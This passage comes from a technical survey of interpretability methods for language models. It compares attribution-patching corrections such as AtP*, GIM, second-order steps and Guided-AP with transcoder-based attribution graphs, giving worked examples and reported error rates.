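$$\frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat\Delta^{(\ell)}\big|$$

The divisor is *L* − 1 because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero.

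In the earlier case, the direct effect is +1.00 and the gradient estimates the indirect effect as −0.99, so the total estimate is 0.01, while the exact effect is 0.10. If the indirect effect passes through one later layer of a 12-layer model, dropping that layer gives 1.00, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.01. The GradDrop score is therefore 1.10/11, or 0.10. It matches the exact effect by coincidence, since the same component in a 24-layer model would score 0.053. GradDrop ranks the component high enough for someone to notice it, but the score is not a reliable effect size and omits the effect's sign.

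The fix requires *L* extra backward passes, though reusing intermediate results can cut that number by about half. This is a significant amount of computation when the fix finds nothing new. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP\* for single prompt pairs but not for averages over many prompts, where cancellation matters less. For those averages, they recommend only the softmax fix for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

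They tested rankings and say they have no evidence on how well the sizes of the estimates match the actual effects. Zhang and Wang report that AtP\* reduced the error for attention heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.9%, but they may not have tested the same method. They wrote their own implementation and describe gradient dropping as suppressing components whose activation region changes. They also say it needs one backward pass, though GradDrop needs one per layer. They patched the outputs of heads, whereas the softmax fix changes only the estimates for queries and keys.

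### Changing the backward rules

RelP, a method by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, replaces the true derivatives in backpropagation with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs. For an activation function *f* with input *z*, it replaces the slope *f′*(*z*) with the ratio *f*(*z*)/*z*. It also treats the normalisation factor as a constant. RelP requires the same amount of computation as attribution patching.

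The ratio is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the current point, so it stays well above zero when the function saturates. It also corrects the sign of the estimate in the earlier GELU example, where a neuron's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output rises by 1. The estimated change is a fall of 0.167 using the slope at −1 and a rise of 0.317 using the ratio. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

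These coefficients can make estimates of single-edge effects worse. In the tanh example, the ratio at an input of 3 is 0.332, so RelP predicts that removing one edge lowers the metric by 0.498. RelP divides the whole output between the two edges, even though either edge alone could maintain most of it. EAP-IG gives the same number for a similar reason.

GIM, the method of Edin and colleagues, modifies the gradient in three places. It computes the softmax derivative at a higher temperature, which makes the attention weights more even. It holds normalisation factors fixed. For a product of two quantities that depend on the same input, it divides the gradient between them to prevent double counting. In the earlier example of a query 4*X* and a key 5*X*, halving the gradient changes the estimate from 360 to the correct 180.

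Zhang and Wang found that GIM made the estimates for the five most important heads significantly worse in 12 of 13 settings. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the error rose from 18.1% to 54.7%. The exception was Greater-Than in the same model, where the error fell from 44.1% to 41.4%. GIM also recovered fewer of the top heads in 17 of 18 comparisons.

The softmax change helps explain this. The earlier head has attention weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 on tokens with values of 1, 1 and 0. Doubling the temperature changes the weights to about 0.454, 0.454 and 0.092. Using these weights in the softmax gradient raises the slope for either of the first two scores from 0.0098 to 0.0417.

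| Change | Exact fall in output | Ordinary gradient | Gradient with evened weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower one score by 5 | 0.019 | 0.049 | 0.208 |
| Lower both scores by 5 | 0.732 | 0.098 | 0.417 |

The modified gradient is much better when both scores change, but much worse when only one does. A per-head test leaves a head's backups in place, so a high score for a redundant head counts as an error, even though that score can help in choosing a circuit.

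Zhang and Wang's results for GIM are not entirely consistent. In a separate test on 20 prompts, GIM reduced the error for heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.6%. That figure is probably a median over all heads, most of which have small effects, so it could improve while the estimates for the top five got worse. Their ranking results for factual recall in Gemma-2-2B are harder to explain. Four ranking scores for GIM match those for plain attribution patching to three decimal places, although GIM's overlap with the true top five heads was 18 percentage points lower. At least one of these sets of results may contain a mistake.

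### Adding the quadratic term

Zhang and Wang's own correction adds the quadratic term to the linear estimate. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and compute the gradient *g* of the metric at the chosen input, keeping the record of operations so that *g* can itself be differentiated.
2. Multiply *g* by *δ* and add up the entries to get one number, treating *δ* as a constant.
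3. Differentiate that number with respect to the same input. The result is *Hδ*.
4. Add ½*δ*ᵀ(*Hδ*) to the linear estimate.

The second differentiation makes the calculation take about 2.8 times as long as attribution patching. On Pythia-410M, the time per prompt rose from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

For one edge in the tanh example, adding the quadratic part (0.0221) to the linear part (0.0148) gives a corrected prediction of a 0.037 fall. This is still less than half of the exact fall, because the curve is nearly flat at the clean input and bends more sharply further from it.

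The multi-step version divides the change into *K* equal parts. At the start of each part, it computes a new gradient and a new Hessian product, then adds up the predictions:

$$\hat\Delta_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left[ \frac{1}{K}\, \delta^\top \nabla F\!\left(r + \tfrac{k}{K}\delta\right) + \frac{1}{2K^2}\, \delta^\top H\!\left(r + \tfrac{k}{K}\delta\right) \delta \right]$$

The cubic bound applies to each part separately. Each part is 1/*K* as long, so its bound is 1/*K*³ as large, and adding *K* of them gives

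$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta_K| \le \frac{L_3\, \|\delta\|^3}{6K^2}$$

Doubling the number of steps cuts this bound to a quarter. Integrated gradients with midpoints converge at the same rate under the same assumption, with a bound of $L_3\|\delta\|^3/(24S^2)$. A second-order step takes two backward passes and a midpoint takes one, so 2*K* midpoints take as many backward passes as *K* second-order steps, and their bound is 16 times smaller.

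The tanh example shows the difference.

| Backward passes for one edge | Second-order steps | Midpoint gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.069 | 0.088 |
| 10 | 0.086 | 0.090 |

Zhang and Wang compared five second-order steps with ten steps of integrated gradients, which takes the same number of backward passes. The second-order method was significantly better in two of nine comparisons, by less than half a percentage point each time, and the other seven were statistical ties. The results don't show an advantage for the midpoints either, though Zhang and Wang don't specify where they placed the points on the path.

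### Cross terms in a shared Hessian product

The one-step correction has a possible advantage over integrated gradients, because every component starts from the same clean run. Zhang and Wang say that they can therefore correct all components together, in two backward passes per prompt, and read each component's correction off the combined product. But if $\delta_j$ is the change in component *j*, the entry they would read for component *i* is

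$$\delta_i^\top (H\delta)_i = \delta_i^\top H_{ii}\, \delta_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\, \delta_j$$

The correction needs only the first term. The others are cross terms, which don't belong in an estimate for patching *i* alone. In the tanh example, the shared product doubles the quadratic part and predicts a fall of 0.059. This is closer to the exact fall of 0.0899 than the proper second-order estimate of 0.037, but only because the interaction has the same sign as the missing higher-order terms.

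Zhang and colleagues use a standard method to remove the interactions. They multiply each component's change by a random +1 or −1, compute the product, undo each component's sign and average over many random choices. The interactions cancel on average but leave noise. For IOI in Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues measured the ratio of the combined size of a component's interactions to its own curvature. The median ratio was 5.8 with 32 heads and 77 with all 1,152. At a ratio of 77, the average would need about 6,000 products before the noise was as small as the curvature itself, while patching every head exactly takes 1,152 forward passes.

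An accurate second-order correction therefore needs a separate product for each component, which removes most of its advantage over exact patching. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a Hessian product took 0.13 seconds, about 15 times as long as an exact measurement, which took 0.009 seconds. Part of the gap comes from running the exact measurements in batches of 16 and the products one at a time.

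This makes the published running times hard to interpret. Zhang and Wang report correcting all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 100 examples in 5.8 seconds. Computing a separate product for each edge and example would require more than three million products in that time, so the figure must be for shared products. But they say they scored each edge in isolation for their benchmark results. They also call ten-step integrated gradients infeasible on Llama-3.1-8B, but report results on the same model for five second-order steps, which by their count take as many backward passes.

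### How much error the correction removes

One second-order step usually reduces the error on typical components substantially. The median error for attention heads fell from 5.1% to 1.3% in GPT-2 small and from 5.4% to 0.5% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In Pythia-410M, it fell from 35.2% to 11.7% for the inputs of MLP neurons but only from 4.3% to 4.0% for their outputs, so a second backward pass is hardly worthwhile for the outputs.

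The table shows the error on the five most important heads, again as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

| Model | Task | Linear estimate | One second-order step | Five steps | Isolated integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | IOI | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
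| Pythia-410M | IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-2 small | Greater-Than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M | Factual recall | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

On IOI in Pythia-410M, applying the correction in a single step more than doubled the error. A large change can cause this if the response bends near the clean input and then levels off. Suppose the input to a tanh rises from 0.66 to 3.66. The output rises by 0.42, but the linear estimate is 2.00. The curve bends downwards most sharply at about 0.66, so the quadratic term subtracts 3.46, and the corrected estimate of −1.47 has the wrong sign. Five shorter steps give 0.37, because each step uses the curvature at its own starting point.

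Five steps also reduced the error in Pythia-410M to 18.0%, only a little below the uncorrected estimate's 22.3%. Zhang and Wang say that the error falls at the predicted 1/*K*² rate, but if all of it did, five steps would have reduced it from 47.5% to about 1.9%. They also emphasise that five second-order steps beat integrated gradients with 35 steps, which had an error of 18.5%. But integrated gradients with ten steps had an error of 17.3%, which was not significantly different from the error with five second-order steps.

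Integrated gradients should get closer to the exact effect with more steps, so an error that stays between 17% and 19% suggests another cause. The factual recall results suggest this too, because two different methods agree to within about half a percentage point, as if both had nearly converged, yet leave errors of 41% and 64%. Possible causes include a mismatch between the intervention that produced the exact effects and the endpoint of the path, and a response so abrupt that the sampled points miss it. Zhang and Wang do not explain the remaining error. Until someone does, the large errors on factual recall are weak evidence about how badly a linear approximation performs there.

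Circuits improved more consistently. Scoring edges with five second-order steps gave a higher CPR and a lower CMD than both EAP and EAP-IG in five of the six benchmark settings. The exception was IOI in Gemma-2 2B, where EAP-IG had the highest CPR and EAP had the lowest CMD.

### Learning the error from exact measurements

Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, measures a few effects exactly and uses the errors in their linear estimates to correct the other estimates. It doesn't model the network's curvature. The correction works if the errors have a pattern.

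On a single prompt, the pattern is a shared offset. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the MLP neurons of one layer at a time, with 256 exact measurements per layer:

1. Sort the neurons by the size of their linear estimates and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Measure 64 neurons exactly, drawn equally from the groups, and subtract each neuron's linear estimate from its measured effect.
3. Take the median of these 64 errors.
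4. Measure the 192 other neurons with the largest estimates.
5. Use the exact effects for the 256 measured neurons, and add the median error to the estimate for every other neuron.

In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the mean absolute error by 17% on IOI, 26% on factual recall and 20% on subject–verb agreement, compared with spending the same time measuring the neurons with the largest estimates. The reductions were 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B.

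The first 64 neurons have to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates and applied it to all the others, the error on IOI in Gemma nearly doubled. Using the mean of the 64 errors instead of the median reduced the gain on IOI from 17% to 5%, because a few very large errors distort the mean. The numerical precision of the 64 measurements also matters. When the gain on IOI was scored against effects whose final step used higher precision, it was 16% if the 64 measurements also had that precision and 10% if they didn't.

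Zhang and colleagues compared several corrections on 30 prompts per task in Gemma-2-9B. Here the error is the total absolute error divided by the total absolute exact effect. The derivative methods corrected the 256 neurons with the largest estimates in a layer of 14,336.

| Method | Error, IOI | Seconds per layer | Error, factual recall | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear estimates only | 1.47% | 0.3 | 1.83% | 0.3 |
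| Measure the largest estimates exactly | 1.29% | 2.6 | 1.73% | 1.3 |
| One second-order step | 1.32% | 18.7 | 1.76% | 18.7 |
| Five second-order steps | 1.31% | 169.2 | 1.76% | 169.2 |
| Isolated integrated gradients, four points | 1.31% | 73.8 | 1.76% | 73.3 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 | 1.23% | 1.3 |
| Measure every neuron exactly | 0% | 125.2 | 0% | 53.4 |

Five second-order steps on 256 neurons took longer than measuring all 14,336 exactly. On factual recall, integrated gradients with only four points also took longer than exact measurement. Even a perfect correction of those 256 neurons would leave the errors of the other 14,080, so the derivative methods all end up at nearly the same error. Guided-AP also improves the estimates for the other neurons.

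Guided-AP isn't always the quickest way to reach a given accuracy. On subject–verb agreement, measuring 32 neurons brought the average error below 1% in 0.43 seconds, while Guided-AP took 1.25 seconds. On factual recall, Guided-AP did not reach 1%, but on IOI it reached 1% 7.9 times faster than exact measurements alone.

Each component's error tends to recur across prompts, and Guided-AP uses this to correct estimates averaged over many prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 prompts, averaged the errors for each measured head, and added the result to that head's average estimate on 100 new prompts. On factual recall, this reduced the error of the average effects by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, without any exact measurements on the new prompts. The measurements covered fewer than a fifth of the heads, and the others kept their original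 estimates.

The same procedure raised the error by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. The procedure mostly measures a head on prompts where the head's linear estimate is large, and the error on those prompts may differ from the error on other prompts. A correction improves a head's average only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. If the true error is 0.1, a correction of 0.15 helps, while one of 0.25 or −0.05 makes the estimate worse.

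The initial measurements also take time. Zhang and colleagues project that, where the correction helps, it makes up for that time after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts. For a shorter analysis, the time is better spent on exact measurements of the prompts in question.

They did not test individual edges. The single-prompt version should be easy to apply to edges, since it needs only a list of estimates and a way to measure some of them. But nobody has shown that edge errors share an offset.

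### Which correction to use

The choice depends on whether one wants single effects or a circuit, and on how many effects one needs.

| Purpose | Method | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect of a few chosen edges | Exact ablation | One forward pass per edge, plus the clean and corrupted runs | Too slow for every edge |
| Queries and keys in saturated attention | AtP\*'s recomputed softmax | Less than two extra forward passes for components, more for edges | Later steps are still linear |
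| Finding components whose routes cancel on one prompt | GradDrop | Up to one backward pass per layer | Loses the sign and gives unreliable sizes |
| Ranking edges for a circuit | EAP-IG or EAP-GP | Several forward and backward passes for all edges | Scores are not single-edge effects |
| Ranking edges with a single backward pass | RelP or GIM | About the same as attribution patching | Can greatly overstate single effects |
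| Studying how curvature affects one edge | Isolated integrated gradients or several second-order steps | More than exact ablation | Too slow for routine use |
| Single effects of thousands of neurons on one prompt | Guided-AP with a shared offset | A few hundred exact measurements per layer | Needs errors that mostly share a sign, and is untested on edges |
| Average effects over thousands of prompts | Guided-AP with an offset for each component | Exact measurements on an initial set of prompts | Can increase the error if those measurements are unrepresentative |

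## Graphs whose edges are linear by construction

The corrections in the previous section leave the network as it is and try to improve the estimate. The alternative is to change the network so that, on a given input, the effect of one part on the next is linear and the gradient gives it exactly. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) do this for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic, and call the result an attribution graph. Its edges have no remainder, but they describe the modified network, so the approximation error is now the difference between that network and the original.

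### Replacing the nonlinear parts

Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with a transcoder, a wide network trained to produce an MLP's output from its input with only a few units active at a time. A transcoder approximates the step from one activation to the next, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes a single activation. Each unit is a feature, with an encoder vector that determines what activates it and a decoder vector that it adds to the output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to analyse circuits through MLPs independently of the input.

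Their version is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the outputs of that layer's MLP and every later MLP. The activation function, JumpReLU, leaves inputs above a threshold unchanged and sets those below it to zero. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token. When it replaced the MLPs, the model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence.

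A local replacement model, built for each prompt, gets closer to the original model. It adds back the difference between each MLP's true output and its reconstruction as a constant, called an error node, and freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original run. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that this model behaves identically to the original, but only on that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it.

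### The weight of an edge

Once the attention patterns and normalisation factors are fixed, each head multiplies what it copies by a constant matrix, and normalisation only multiplies by a constant number. What a feature adds to the stream therefore reaches a later feature through linear steps. At each layer, it either stays at its own position unchanged or moves through a head, which multiplies it by the attention weight and the head's output-value matrix. Multiplying the steps along each route and adding up all the routes gives a single matrix, *J*.

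Let the source feature *s* have activation $a_s$ and decoder vector $d_s^{\ell}$ for layer ℓ, and let the target feature *t* have encoder vector $e_t$. The weight of the edge is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\ell})^\top J_{\ell \to t}\; e_t$$

The sum covers every layer to which *s* contributes before *t* reads the stream. The total input to *t*, before its threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges from features, token embeddings and error nodes, plus any constant bias:

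$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Setting *s* to zero and holding all other features constant therefore lowers $h_t$ by exactly $A_{s \to t}$, however large $a_s$ is. Like EAP's formula, this one multiplies an upstream output by a downstream gradient, but here the gradient is constant from the clean value to zero.

EAP measures every edge's effect on one metric, so it needs only one backward pass. An attribution graph measures effects on each active feature, which takes one backward pass per target feature. With 88 active features per token, a 20-token prompt has 1,760 targets. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes save time by working back from the logits and expanding only the most influential nodes. Training the transcoder takes much more compute. They estimate that it takes about 210 hours on an H100 graphics processor for Gemma 2 2B and 3,844 hours for the 9B model.

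### From edges to paths

A feature can also affect another through features in between. Suppose feature A has an activation of 2 and feeds both B and C, and B also feeds C. The weights per unit of activation are 1.5 from A to B, 0.5 from B to C and 0.25 from A to C. B receives 3 from A and 1 from a token embedding, so its activation is 4. C receives 2 from B and 0.5 from A, for a total of 2.5.

Removing A directly lowers C's input by 0.5. The path through B contributes 2 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the total fall is 2. The effect of a path is the source's activation multiplied by the per-unit weights along it. Multiplying the path's two edge weights, 3 and 2, would give 6 instead of 1.5, because the product would also include B's activation of 4.

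If *W* is the matrix of per-unit weights between active features, with targets as rows, the effects along all paths of every length add up to

$$W + W^2 + W^3 + \dots = (I - W)^{-1} - I$$

The series ends after finitely many terms because edges only run forward through the network.

Ameisen and colleagues use a modified version of this sum to decide which nodes to keep. They take the absolute values of the edge weights, scale the edges into each node to add up to 1, and apply the same formula. In the example, A's influence on C is 0.2 directly and 0.8 × 0.75 through B, or 0.8 in total. This equals the true proportional fall, 2 out of 2.5, because every edge is positive. When two paths cancel, the influence can be large even though the net effect is zero. Influence therefore measures importance and does not predict the direction of an effect. Pruning by influence typically removes about 90%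 of the nodes and leaves about one edge in 500.

### The earlier version by Ge and colleagues

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had already built a graph of this kind for GPT-2 small in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They used a separate transcoder for each MLP and sparse autoencoders for the embeddings and attention outputs, and held the attention patterns fixed. Each feature had a ReLU activation, so when active it equalled a weighted sum of its inputs.

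In one example, a feature that fires on an opening square bracket activates another that fires on text inside brackets. At three positions, the first feature contributed 104.1%, 102.6% and 314.2% of the second feature's activation. Contributions can exceed 100% because other edges are negative, and in this case features for closing brackets push the activation down.

Ge and colleagues find a circuit by tracing backward from an output and stopping at any node whose attribution, its activation times the gradient, falls below a threshold. The attributions of earlier nodes therefore exclude paths through nodes left out of the circuit. On 20 IOI prompts, this method recovered more of the logit for a given number of nodes than removing low-scoring nodes after a complete backward pass.

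They also prove that the output's activation equals the sum of the attributions of all the leaf nodes, which are the nodes with no inputs. They do this by replacing each active node with the weighted sum of its inputs, and repeating until only leaves remain. Transcoders have a bias that their graph formula leaves out, so the bias has to count as a leaf too.

Ge and colleagues use this theorem to score a circuit without rerunning the model, and they consider it an advantage that backup components can't interfere. But the score uses the ReLU states from the original run, even though they remove all reconstruction errors from the circuit. Suppose a feature receives +3 from a reconstruction error and −2 from elsewhere, so its activation is 1. If the model were rerun without the error, the feature would switch off, but the backward calculation still passes on −2. Because the score excludes backup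 behaviour, it also doesn't measure what the original model would do after an ablation. Ameisen and colleagues keep the errors as nodes, which shows how much of each feature's input is unexplained.

### Where the approximation error goes

Like the frozen model that Nanda suggested, the graph omits effects on where heads attend. Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it does not show why the heads attended to that token. If an intervention on "Aunt" redirected those heads, the graph would not show the effect. Ameisen and colleagues say that this limitation makes many of their graphs essentially useless. Freezing the normalisation factors also leaves out the rescaling that occurs when an ablation changes the length of the stream.

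Error nodes hide a different mistake. Write an MLP's output as the transcoder's reconstruction *T*(*x*) plus an error *ε*(*x*). When an intervention changes the input by *δ*, the true change in output is

$$\big[T(x+\delta) - T(x)\big] + \big[\varepsilon(x+\delta) - \varepsilon(x)\big]$$

The local replacement model includes only the first bracket because it treats the error as a constant. The second bracket may be large even when the error on the original prompt is small.

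In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the Jacobian (the matrix of all first derivatives) of an MLP in Gemma 3 4B with that of its transcoder. The cosine similarity was about 0.3, where 1 means the two matrices are identical up to a positive scale factor. At that value, even the best rescaling of the transcoder's Jacobian leaves about 91% of the squared norm of the MLP's Jacobian unexplained. Nearly all the agreement came from features that closely match a single MLP neuron. The other features alone reached a similarity of only about 0.05.

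This is a serious reason to doubt edges through features that don't resemble neurons, but it doesn't measure their error. The cosine weights every input direction equally, while an ablation moves the input in only one. The local slope can also predict the effect of a large ablation poorly, as the earlier tanh and GELU examples show, so a transcoder whose slope differs from the MLP's could still predict that effect well. Shabalin and Piotrowski ablated the contributions of neuron-like features involved in addition, which cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, but they did not test whether transcoders respond to interventions as the original MLPs do.

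Thresholds cause an error within the replacement model. In the example with A, B and C, suppose B's threshold is 1.2. Halving A lowers B's input from 4 to 2.5, so B stays on and C falls by 1, as the path calculation predicts. Removing A completely lowers B's input to 1, so B switches off and C loses its whole input of 2.5 instead of the predicted 2. A direct edge correctly gives the change in the next feature's input, but path effects hold only while the intermediate features stay on.

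An intervention can also switch on a feature that was inactive and therefore has no node in the graph. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that activate for known people suppress features for declining to answer. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan would by default omit the suppressed features, although removing the known-person features might activate them.

### Comparing predictions with interventions

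Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that passes through no error node. The completeness score, which gives partial credit, is the share of the input to the influential nodes that does not come from error nodes. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 when each layer had its own transcoder. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, reaches about 0.8 and 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

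Such averages hide individual failures. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a malware request written with scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. More importantly, neither score involves intervening on the original model. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies attribution graphs to an image generator, points out that testing a graph inside its own replacement model is circular.

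Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded how the activations of later features changed in the original model. The Spearman correlation between a feature's influence on a later feature and the measured effect was 0.72. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so this result gives little information about the sizes of the effects. Both quantities were also unsigned. Attention patterns were frozen during the ablations, so the test excludes any error from attention.

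Part of the agreement is automatic. Each ablation changed the MLP outputs in three consecutive layers and held them fixed, so knock-on effects could begin only after the last of the three. Because attention was also frozen, a direct edge describes almost the same linear calculation as the experiment. Ameisen and colleagues say that experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm direct edges, and that the real test is whether the later links in a chain respond as expected. The figure of 0.72 does not separate direct edges from these later links.

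A more demanding test applied the same perturbation to the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the resulting changes in their activations. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the error is normalised by the squared size of the true change, the difference between the two changes was about 63% as large as the true change. A cosine similarity of 0.8 would leave an error of 0.36 even with perfect scaling, so most of the error at that layer was in the direction of the change.

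The errors grew considerably over further layers. The direction gradually became less accurate, while the size could be far off, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation factors are the cause. The test also froze attention in both models, so the discrepancies would probably be larger if attention could change.

The case studies by Ameisen and colleagues look more successful partly because the tests were less demanding. The researchers usually altered a group of related features, checked the direction of the effects and used whichever range of layers gave the largest effect. Setting features to zero often changed the output too little, so they had to use negative multiples of the original values. The experiments support the broad roles of the groups, but they don't show that individual edge weights are accurate.

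*DifFRACT* compared predicted influence with the effects of single-feature ablations in the original FLUX.1 [schnell] image generator, and reports agreement comparable to that of Ameisen and colleagues. The 86 target features came from the paper's own case studies, so they may not be typical.

### Explaining the attention patterns

An attention score, before the softmax, is the product of a query and a key, and both are linear in the stream once the normalisation factors are fixed. If features with activations $a_i$ and directions $v_i$ make up the stream at the query position, and features with activations $b_j$ and directions $u_j$ make up the stream at the key position, the score is

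$$\sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; v_i^\top W_{QK}\, u_j \;+\; \text{terms with biases and reconstruction errors}$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Ge and colleagues used this expansion to explain a head in GPT-2 that copies repeated text. It attended to the right place because a feature for the current token, "Web", matched a feature for "the previous token was Web". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the idea to whole attribution graphs.

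The expansion is exact, but each of its terms depends on a pair of features, so the effects of removing single features don't sum to the effect of removing them together, as with edges in series. With 100 features at each position, each head has 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of positions. The softmax still makes each attention weight depend on the scores of all the other tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides the score among features in a similar way and reports how much remains unexplained.

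Explaining a head's scores is useful only if the head matters to the edge. An edge that spans several layers can pass through many combinations of heads. Over five layers of GPT-2 small, with 12 heads or the residual connection at each step, there are 371,293 routes, not counting the different positions a signal could pass through. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing a sparse autoencoder after every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer and splits into a sum over that layer's heads. But because these edges pass through real MLPs, which are nonlinear, Kamath and colleagues use gradients for those parts, which brings back the approximation that transcoders were meant to remove.

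They tested the method on the "Aunt Sally" prompt by scaling down the features for an aunt's or uncle's name, but only where those features entered the keys of the relevant heads. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts instead. They had to alter 3–10% of all heads to get this result. When they froze the attention of the other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough, which suggests that later heads normally shift their attention to compensate. Ordinary attribution graphs and tests with frozen attention don't capture this compensation.

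Other researchers change the attention layers. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that it uses fewer attention connections. After this training, 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions accounted for 90% of an edge's attribution. The graph is simpler, but it describes the retrained model, not the original GPT-2. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces both attention and MLPs with sparse units. It recovers the text-copying circuit in a two-layer model, but that model was too limited to show much else.

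### The right output by the wrong route

A replacement model can reproduce every activation and still have the wrong edges. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a small network with hand-set weights. The network takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. Four neurons in the first layer detect the possible differences:

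$$\begin{aligned} e &= \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f &= \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\ g &= \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h &= \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1) \end{aligned}$$

One neuron in the second layer combines them: $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table and supplied the second layer's output directly. For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), *e*, *g* and *i* are all 1, and ablating the edge from *e* to *i* in the real network lowers *i* to 0. The transcoder's graph lacks that edge, so the predicted effect is zero. Perfect reconstruction leaves nothing for the error nodes to hold, so the replacement and completeness scores would also be perfect. Separate transcoders for each layer did recover the two steps.

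The training objective encourages this shortcut because it penalises active features, and a feature that is already active can contribute to further layers with little added penalty. The usual penalty for one feature that contributes equally to *N* layers is about √*N* times the penalty for contributing to one layer, while using a separate feature for each layer would make it about *N* times as large.

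Real models show signs of the same bias. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders for each layer had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contribution to the top prediction came from features in the first two layers of the cross-layer graph, but the contribution was spread across all layers in the graph built from separate transcoders.

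The two kinds of graph can also give conflicting explanations. When Gemma-2-2B recites the MIT software licence and predicts "sell", the graph from separate transcoders includes general features for present-tense verbs. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling" in the real licence and shifted predictions in an invented licence towards participles such as "publishing" and "printing". The cross-layer graph had no such features, which made the prediction look like pure memorisation. The paper acknowledges that the cross-layer explanation could still be right, since nobody knows the true circuit, but the successful intervention on new text is evidence for the explanation with general features.

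## Checking estimates before relying on them

A researcher who has run EAP on GPT-2 small has 32,491 scores but has not intervened on any edge. The checks below add interventions where they are most informative. Each supports a different claim: that a particular edge has a certain effect, that the ranking missed no large effects, that a set of edges can do the task together, or that the result holds for other prompts. Kramár and colleagues also suggest choosing checks based on which errors would matter.

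### Measuring the top of the list

The first step is to ablate, one at a time, the edges with the largest absolute scores. This replaces their estimates with exact effects, which removes any overestimates and wrong signs among them. This check is necessary when a paper names individual edges.

Checking works best on new prompt pairs. An edge may have a high score partly because it mattered more than usual on the prompts used for the ranking, and an exact measurement on the same prompts would also overstate its usual importance.

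Measuring edges this way doesn't rule out large effects further down the list, no matter how many edges a researcher measures. On IOI in GPT-2 small, measuring the top 20 heads would miss head 11 in layer 4, the false negative discussed earlier.

### Sampling the low-scoring edges

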